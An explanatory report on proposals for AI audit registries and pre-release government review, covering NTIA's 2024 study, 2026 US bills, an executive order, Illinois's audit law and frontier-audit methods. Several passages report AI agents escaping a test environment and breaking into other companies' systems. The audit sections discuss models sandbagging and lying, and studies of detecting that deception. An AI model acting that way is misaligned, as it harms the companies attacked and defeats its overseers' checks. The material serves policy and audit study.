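# Public registries of AI audits and government review of AI models before release

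## What the two proposals are and where they come from

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), a study of how to hold the makers and users of AI systems to account. Ellen Goodman was the principal author, but the recommendations are the agency's. Near the end, the report makes two proposals. The federal government could keep a national registry of AI audits, where people could look up the results of independent checks on AI systems. It could also review and certify high-risk AI systems before their makers release them. Other fields have long had similar requirements. US companies that sell shares to the public must have outside auditors check their accounts,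 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines many medical devices before they go on sale.

The study grew out of a public consultation. NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which contained 34 questions, in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), the introduction to the finished study, attributes about 1,250 of them to private individuals and about 175 to organisations. Industry supplied 48% of the organisations' comments, advocacy groups 37% and research bodies 15%. The registry ideas came from these comments. Microsoft suggested a national registry of high-risk systems, which would give people without technical training an overview of each system in use and of the steps taken to protect rights and safety. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested a government registry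 of professional audit reports, open to the public on request.

### The list in section 6.3.2

Both proposals appear in section 6.3.2, which lists seven tasks for what NTIA called cross-sectoral capacity, meaning staff and powers that serve every industry, whereas most US regulators deal with one. The government would maintain a national registry of high-risk AI deployments, a database of adverse incidents and "a national registry of disclosable AI system audits". It would also carry out pre-release review and certification "for high-risk deployments and/or systems or models", and periodically collect evidence that systems already in use still do what their makers claim, which NTIA called "claim substantiation". The remaining tasks are to coordinate audit standards at home and to coordinate with friendly governments abroad.

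The section has little more on either proposal, with only eight words on the audit registry and eleven on the pre-release review. The glossary does not define "disclosable". There is no named agency to do the work (the new capacity would be useful "wherever housed"), no penalty for staying out of the registry, and no threshold for counting a system as high-risk. Alan Davidson, who then ran NTIA, told reporters that high risk would look different in different sectors (Axios, 2024). Goodman saw one promising model for setting the threshold in draft guidance from the White House budget office, which listed AI uses that federal agencies should presume to affect people's rights or safety, with exemptions depending on context.

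In an earlier chapter, Goodman wrote that any audit registry would have to balance openness against the danger of showing attackers where an AI system is weak. The word "disclosable" presumably reflects that condition. On this reading, a disclosable audit is one that its owner can publish, in whole or in part, without exposing trade secrets, personal data or security-sensitive detail. NTIA did not say who would decide what could be published.

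### From information to consequences

The argument behind the list starts from what developers, their customers and the people affected may not know. An employer who buys a program to sort job applications needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The developer can find this out, but the employer usually cannot. The applicants may not know that a program is used to sort their applications, and the developer may not know how its customers use the product.

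Goodman described the remedy as a chain with three links. The first link is information. Developers publish what data they used, how they tested the system and where it performs badly, and outsiders learn the rest through access to the system itself. The second link is independent evaluation, because documents are of little use until someone competent has checked them. Companies can and should test their own products, and Goodman conceded that internal testing was more mature than external testing, but a company judging itself has reasons to be lenient. The third link is consequences, which can come from a regulator, a court that awards damages, or customers who go elsewhere. Without consequences the other two links achieve little, which is why NTIA insisted that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable.

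Goodman wrote only that an audit registry "would foster additional accountability", but it fairly clearly joins the second link in the chain to the third, because a buyer, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer cannot act on an audit that stays in the developer's files. Pre-release review moves the second link earlier, so that somebody outside the company has looked at the system before it reaches the public. Goodman held that developers should carry the burden of proving that their systems work as claimed, and thought that a little extra friction before release could give the rest of the accountability system "breathing room" to catch up.

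The chain is sensible, but the registry is only as good as the audits in it. Goodman had earlier helped coin the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. A public registry full of weak audits would falsely reassure more people than having no registry, so the case for the registry depends on who the auditors are and what they check.

### Why some systems and not all

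NTIA wanted audits of high-risk systems to be compulsory where the law allowed, but judged that the government could not yet require them for every such system. One obstacle, according to commenters, was a shortage of people able to do the work. One group, GovAI, thought that only a few individuals and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. Auditors also lacked agreed standards, and the main international standards bodies take roughly three years to get a standard from proposal to publication. Cost was also a concern. A branch of the US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, though another commenter thought this modest compared with the cost of building the system.

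Goodman recognized a circular problem. Few firms will train auditors until a law requires audits, but a law that requires audits before there are auditors will lead to delays or rubber stamps. She proposed adopting the requirement but postponing its start, on the theory that a firm date would create the profession. This seems right, but she offered no test for when the profession would be ready, and a requirement without a date doesn't force anyone to act.

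Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation disputed the premise on the day of publication. In a statement carried by ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that American businesses should hire AI developers and engineers rather than auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster to changing technology. The point about voluntary frameworks has some force while standards are unsettled, but a participant in the consultation said that companies have few incentives to commission outside audits unless a law or a client demands them.

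Certifying every system raised a different objection, which was that there would be too many of them. Goodman expected AI to end up in so many products and processes that certifying each one would be impractical, and cited the security firm Trail of Bits, which had warned that common definitions of AI are too broad to separate it from other software. A rule for all AI would then come close to a rule for all software. The shortage of auditors might ease with time, but this problem gets worse as AI spreads. The certification proposal is therefore limited to "high-risk" systems, for which NTIA gave health care and finance as example sectors.

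Some commenters wanted to go further for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of these models, and Microsoft also endorsed licensing. Opponents replied that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, licence

These terms overlap in the debate and in NTIA's study, which uses "evaluation" to cover audits and describes licensing as a form of mandatory certification. Using the hiring program as an example makes them easier to tell apart.

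An *evaluation* is a test of what the program does. Testers might give it a thousand pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and count how often it rejects each version. The developer can run this test alone in an afternoon.

An *audit* is an independent check against stated criteria that ends in a written report. An outside firm might repeat the name test, read the developer's records on training data, and ask whether anyone in the company has the authority to fix a fault. Verifying only the developer's own claims is easier, because the answer is closer to yes or no and consumer protection law already punishes false advertising. But a developer who claims little will pass such an audit, so Goodman wanted audits to apply outside criteria as well.

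In *certification*, an independent body uses such a check to decide whether the program meets criteria set in advance, for instance that its rejection rates for men and women differ by no more than a fixed margin. The certificate tells readers only that the program passed, while an audit gives them pages of mixed findings.

A *licence* is permission. Until an authority grants it, the company may not sell the program, however good its audits are.

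"Registry" also needs defining, because registries differ in what each entry describes. In a registry of audits, an entry describes one check, such as an auditor's examination of a hiring program in May, with the criteria used and the results. In a registry of models, an entry describes a product, such as a new language model, with its release date and maker. A registry of developers lists companies, perhaps every firm that trains models above a certain size, and may contain no information about any particular model. A registry of deployments lists uses, such as a city police department's use of a face-matching program for a particular purpose. Governments already keep some registries of their own deployments. Goodman pointed to the US government's online list of its AI uses and to a Connecticut law that requires a public inventory of the state's systems. NTIA's list in section 6.3.2 includes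 registries of audits and deployments, but not of models or developers.

### Degrees of compulsion

Schemes for review before release differ most in how much they ask of a developer and in whether anyone can stop the release. They run roughly from mild to severe:

| Degree | What the developer does | What can hold up the release |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tells the government that a model exists or is on its way | Nothing |
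| Give access | Lets officials or their delegates use the model early | Nothing, apart from any agreed waiting time |
| Undergo review | Cooperates with an examination that ends in findings | Persuasion, or fear of bad findings |
| Obtain certification | Submits the model for a check against set criteria | A failed check, if the law or buyers insist on the certificate |
| Obtain a licence | Applies for permission and waits | A refusal, or no answer |

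How far down the table a scheme goes doesn't determine whether it is legally required. For example, notification can be a legal duty backed by fines, while certification can be voluntary. Goodman thought a voluntary certificate, if rigorous and independent, could help buyers and push companies to compete on trustworthiness.

Real schemes also combine several degrees of oversight. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale, most in the middle class need a notification that the agency reviews, and most in the highest class need the agency's approval. Goodman thought the notification route could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems, though it might slow development. Microsoft's licensing proposal also included milder steps, starting with advance notice of large training runs, followed by risk assessments and outside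 testing.

NTIA's phrase "review and certification" covers the third and fourth rows of the table. Elsewhere in the study, the agency said that independent evaluation or certification should be mandatory in some circumstances, and that for some models it should happen before release. It did not say whether failing would block a model from sale or only serve as a warning.

### Revocation and return

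NTIA's recommendations were not binding. The law firm Wiley told clients in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* that the study had no immediate or direct impact on the private sector, though federal agencies might use it as a roadmap. NTIA had promised to work with companies and other parts of government to carry out the recommendations, which it presented as a natural sequel to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration revoked that order on its first day in office in January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois recounts, and went on to resist proposals that it thought might impede innovation.

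The administration changed course because of concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Anthropic at first refused to release the model to the public in 2026 because it could expose vulnerabilities in computer systems, including those of banks, governments and hospitals. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access before release, according to the accounting firm EY. President Trump followed on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access and disclaims any mandatory licence.

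NTIA had worried about biased hiring tools and false marketing as well as safety, and it wanted information to reach buyers, courts and the public. When the idea returned in 2026, the concern was cyberattacks and national security, and the information goes first to the government. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported that the administration had not published the framework by September 10.

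## Which models and companies would be covered

NTIA proposed to audit and review "high-risk" AI without giving a threshold for risk. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress and the White House tried to set more exact criteria, based on the computing power used to develop a model, its abilities, its score on a secret test, and its developer's revenue and spending. These are all loose proxies for danger, so every rule misses some dangerous models or covers some harmless ones.

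### Computing power

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses computing power as its first test for coverage. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), lists five cosponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the larger developers to pay for outside audits.

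The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action as of September 9. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had been pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it that month. On September 16, Trahan's office announced that she had also joined a wider appeal to House leaders (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

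The bill applies to any "frontier model", which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad set of data and can adapt to many tasks. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to reach the threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

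A threshold based on the computing used to train a model is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. But the amount of computing used in training is only loosely related to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses once it is running, though extra time to reason can make a model considerably better at hard problems.

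Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold and would have to consider doing so every two years, but only Congress could lower it. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, since more and more ordinary firms will be able to train above 10^26 operations. But the Under Secretary must also consider more efficient algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower it. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the same threshold and makes it even harder to adjust. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would need a joint resolution of Congress to take effect, as Biometric Update explained in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

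### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Any company that has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

A "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit and register with the government. To count as large, a company and its affiliates must have taken in more than $50 million over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large frontier developer", the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government, to assess it continuously.

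The sponsors wanted to spare smaller firms. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in a statement that not every AI developer should face the same regulation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Different requirements are reasonable for paperwork, because a company that spends billions on AI can afford an auditor.

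Because a developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory could have the most powerful model in the world and no duty to commission an audit. If it raised $20 billion from investors, spent all of it on training and sold almost nothing for three years, its low revenue would keep it in the lowest tier. Dropping the revenue test would fix this. The spending test alone would still protect small firms, since few of them have a billion dollars to spend.

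### Capability

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would select models by capability rather than by computing power or money. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in July as S.5061. It would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, the government's standards institute, would develop the tests that define "high performance." Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release and enter the model in a public registry.

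A rule based on what a model can do comes much closer to what people are worried about. It would apply to a small company with a dangerous model, and to a system that combines several models, none of which is remarkable alone. But nobody can know whether a model qualifies until someone tests it, and the tester will usually be the developer, which has an interest in the result.

The words "could be modified" make it harder to tell which models are covered. A skilled team can improve most strong models at most tasks with some extra training, so a cautious lawyer could read the phrase as covering nearly every capable model, while others could wait for the Board to object. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), told developers to be ready to document why they think a model is or isn't covered, and warned that the Board's tests could change over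 time.

The bill would not delay the duty to give the NSA access, but it would give the Board up to 120 days to hold its first meeting and set no deadline for finishing its tests. Developers could therefore owe the government access for some months under a definition that nobody had yet turned into a test. This may never happen, as King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

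### A classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also covers models based on capability, but only their capability in cyber operations. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring this. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models", and the government then invites their developers to share them early.

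If the test were published, attackers could learn which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But keeping it secret means a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies. The order lets developers ask the government about a model under development, but this only helps a small firm if it knows it should ask.

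The test also leaves out dangers other than hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to possible gaps if the government sets narrow criteria or if major developers decline to take part.

The voluntary framework that followed in August seems to have made the boundary vaguer. Officials showed it to selected companies, and sources briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Scoop*) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, writes that people familiar with the framework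 expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to SpaceX or Meta.

"State-of-the-art" is an odd standard for a security rule because it is relative to other models. A model that can break into banks this year will no longer be state of the art next year if better models have come out, but it will still be able to break into the banks that haven't fixed their flaws. Some will have fixed them by then, but probably not all.

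The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know in *The Many Open Questions*. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objected that only big companies had read the rules.

### Use in a sensitive setting

Whether NTIA considers a system "high-risk" depends mostly on how people use it. A simple program that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first may therefore need an audit even if a far more powerful model that writes advertising copy does not. This approach suits the harms NTIA had in mind, such as biased hiring, which have little to do with how much computing power a developer used.

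Deciding coverage by a model's use works badly for general-purpose models. Developers release them before anyone knows all their uses, and a customer can quickly switch one from advertising to medical advice. A review before release would have to guess at the uses or treat every general-purpose model as high-risk because someone will eventually put it to a sensitive use, and NTIA's wording allows either approach.

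### Four developers under the rules

Four invented companies show how far the rules diverge.

*Midway* is a mid-sized firm that trained a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has taken in $400 million and spent $600 million on AI. Its model is good but well behind the leaders. Hospitals use it to sort patients by urgency.

*Colossus* has taken in $60 billion and spent $90 billion. Its closed model used far more than 10^26 operations and is among the best in the world at hacking.

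*Lockpick* is a small firm whose closed, general-purpose model used only 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The firm concentrated on computer security, and its model finds and exploits software flaws about as well as Colossus's does.

*Commons* trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it. It has taken in $3 billion and spent $2 billion. The model is mediocre at hacking, but outsiders could train it to hack well.

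| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Act | Executive order and framework (voluntary) | NTIA's "high-risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Yes, lowest tier | Only if someone could modify the model to do dangerous tasks well | Probably not | Yes, in hospitals |
| Colossus | Yes, top tier | Yes | Yes | Depends on the customer's use |
| Lockpick | No | Yes, if the Board's tests include hacking | Probably, if officials know about it | Unclear |
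| Commons | Yes, middle tier | Probably, because outsiders could modify it | No, because it is open-weight | Depends on the user's use |

The FRONTIER Act would impose no requirements on Lockpick, even though the company's model is the kind that worried the White House. Congress could lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, but that would also cover many ordinary chatbots. It would probably be better to keep the threshold, which lets most companies quickly tell whether they are covered, and add a capability test for models below it. Lockpick would then have to test its model for a few dangerous skills, while a small firm that makes translation software could do a much shorter check.

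### When a modified model counts as new

Developers often change their models, so a rule about new models needs a way to tell a new model from an improved version of an old one. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill's examples of substantial modifications are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

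If Colossus let its chatbot operate a customer's computer, that change would probably qualify, but a new tone of voice would not. The definition is somewhat circular, because a change qualifies if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and someone has to assess the risk to find that out. Large developers would describe in their safety frameworks how they decide. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue criteria, which would matter a great deal because many changes fall between the two examples above.

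The bill is less clear about retraining. Suppose Colossus trains its released model for another two months, makes it much better at hacking and offers it to the same customers in the same way. The deployment has hardly changed, but the company would owe a new report if the retrained model counts as "new", a term the bill does not define.

Modifying another developer's model raises a separate problem. Suppose a university downloads the Commons model and fine-tunes it with a tiny amount of computing. The bill adds later fine-tuning to the original total, so the university's version is over 10^26 operations. It is arguable whether the university has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. I expect the sponsors would say no, but they could easily make that explicit in the definition.

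The Secure AI Act applies when a provider introduces a model into commerce. Neither its pre-release provisions nor the executive order includes a rule for updates. A developer could put a modest version through the 21 days of access, release it, and then improve it in stages without a clear duty to provide access again.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their best models themselves for months before selling them, and some they may never sell. A review tied to release comes too late to prevent problems in the meantime. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Kelley reports that after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Subramanyam sought new language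 in the FRONTIER Act on containing models.

Even without that language, the FRONTIER Act goes further on internal use than the other schemes. If Colossus used its next model only internally, it would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. Its IVO would also have to examine internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use in an emergency, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Midway, in the lowest tier, would not have to file regular reports on an internal model, but it would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours. The public would not see a report on either company's model until the company deployed it to outsiders.

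The Secure AI Act would apply to Colossus's internal model only once the company introduced it into commerce, which most naturally means offering it to others. The executive order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but the early access period is counted back from the planned date of release to trusted partners. Without a planned release, that period can't be determined.

### Open-weight models

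The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not distinguish between open and closed models, and its sponsors' summary lists no exemption for open ones. A company that first sold access to a model and later published the weights would have to report twice. The White House framework, by contrast, leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios also reported that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release.

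Supporters of the exemption can point out that open models are less capable. In August, Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that open models did not yet match the top US models. Supporters can also cite competition with China, whose developers release many open models. A US review would delay American open models while users went on downloading Chinese ones. A week before the White House meetings, 25 technology companies argued in a published letter that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem, as Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*.

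During the 30-day review, developers are supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. These conditions would also be a lot of trouble for a small team that plans to put the model on a public website the following month.

One argument against exempting open models is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government could not have cut off access if thousands of people had already copied the model. Users can also train away an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot see what they do with it. Review before release may therefore be the government's only safeguard for an open model, while it is one of several for a closed model.

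The argument that open models should be exempt because they are less capable is also weaker than it seems. The executive order already sets a threshold, and a model with poor hacking abilities falls below it whether it is open or closed. For weak open models, the exemption only spares developers some uncertainty. It changes which models are covered only when an open model becomes capable enough to meet the threshold, which is when a review would be most useful.

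The White House might later review open models that are exempt at first if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua. That would help only if officials learned of the jump before the weights were public, and the framework gives open developers no reason to tell them. A short capability test before release, with a full review only for models that do alarmingly well, would solve most of this problem with little burden on developers like Commons. Neither the test nor the exemption would do anything about Chinese open models.

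## How an independent audit is done and who may do it

Colossus, the invented company whose model is among the best in the world at hacking, would need an outside audit every year under the FRONTIER Act. Its auditor would have few existing audits to learn from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an audit could work and reports that, as of December 2025, nobody was yet doing the full version. It cites one review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an early example of a limited audit. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR and other organisations that do such testing, so they know the work well but might also benefit from a law that required it.

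### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company begin by agreeing on the scope. Brundage and colleagues would include four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting important files; theft of the model or of users' data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want the auditor to look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the company. For example, Colossus's public chatbot might be well guarded while its engineers use an experimental version with far fewer restrictions, or while the servers that store the model's weights have poor security.

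The auditor then needs criteria to measure the company against. These can come from laws, technical standards, common industry practice and the company's own promises, but there is no accepted set detailed enough for frontier models. "Tests for dangerous hacking skills before release" is a weak criterion, because a company could satisfy it with an easy test. A better one would name the kind of test, the tools the model may use, and the score at which the company has to add safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions and pass marks before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

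The auditor then needs access to the model, which companies often resist giving. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send the model prompts and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access adds all of them, including the weights. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards, because refusals hide what the model could do if someone got around them. To protect its secrets, the company can require auditors to work at its offices or on its devices. But it should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

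Outsiders often get much less than this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

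Once it has access, the auditor runs its own tests and repeats some of the company's. It attacks the safeguards as a determined criminal would, and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use. It also has to consider whether the model is "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose to avoid setting off safety measures. The auditor interviews staff about things it can't test. If Colossus gave its head of safety the power to delay a release, for example, the auditor would ask them whether anyone had ever used that power, and compare their answers with the records of past releases.

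The auditor sends its draft findings to the company, which can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. This is fair, but it also lets the company argue for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues would limit the company's comments to set stages of the audit, record its objections, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The audit ends with a report that gives the auditor's opinion, the reasons for it, and how confident the auditor is. The report also explains what the auditor examined and left out, and what the company should fix. The lead auditor may have to sign it, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. However, an opinion about AI goes out of date quickly. If Colossus lets its chatbot control customers' computers a week after the audit, the findings about the old chatbot may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching conditions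 to each opinion and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They also propose examining slow-changing things such as management once or twice a year, reviewing each release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring the product's behaviour continuously by computer.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both end with "we found no serious problems", but the longer one is much better evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit's conclusion. They also made the cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

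| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude about Colossus | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that take more effort to bring out; staff ignoring written policy; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
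| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Colossus's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Colossus has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
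| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Colossus kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new tricks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes between the second and third levels. Up to AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is honest but perhaps careless. From AAL-3 on, the auditor looks for deliberate deception, which takes far more access because a dishonest company will not volunteer the evidence. AAL-3 would still not satisfy someone who expected Colossus to cheat at every opportunity, so Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such sceptics. They think the United States and China might need it if they ever agree on common safety rules and want to check on each other.

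They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. AAL-1 is a low minimum. They acknowledge that it relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and that some other professions would not call it an audit. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become practical by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

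Cost is a poor reason for the largest companies to stop at AAL-1. Colossus spends about $30 billion a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.003% to its spending. The price is a bigger burden for smaller firms, and companies of every size face a shortage of people who can do the audits.

### How much access is enough

More access seems better for an auditor, but it also exposes more of a company's secrets. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to measure how much access helps. A small neural network acted as the auditor in each. The researchers varied how much of the model's internal workings this network could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

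The first simulation was an audit for bias. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no programs, and the auditor estimated the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each program's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing the program's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because bias of this kind is a pattern in the answers, which an auditor can find by collecting enough of them.

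Cheating was much harder to detect from outside. In the second simulation, a company sometimes answered the auditor's question with the program's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large it was. Access to the program's raw numerical output added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. With access to all three, the auditor still averaged only about 0.7.

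In the third simulation, the auditor had to spot lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 example replies and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average, and making the auditor 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

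Those high scores came from lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training examples often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor learned features specific to one kind of lie. A real audit would mostly be concerned with lies that nobody told the model to tell, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how such a tool would perform in practice.

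The programs in the first two simulations had only five inputs each, so their exact numbers will not carry over to a frontier model. But the results are a good reason not to set a single level of access in law for every audit. Colossus could allow many queries for a bias audit and keep its internals private. An audit that looks for deception by the model or the company would probably need more than queries.

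### What Illinois requires and Congress is considering

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

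Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Colossus would need an audit, and so would Commons, the invented maker of an open model, if its sales were spread fairly evenly over the past three years. Midway earns too little to be covered, and Lockpick used too little computing power. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

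The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a very similar yearly audit for large developers. It adds a separate, continuing assessment of very large developers by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2028 | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence |
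| Main question | Did the company meet the state's safety rules, which include following its own framework? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the company's other safety work good enough? |
| Who may do it | Any competent third party | Any competent third party | Only a licensed IVO |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | All "materials" reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |

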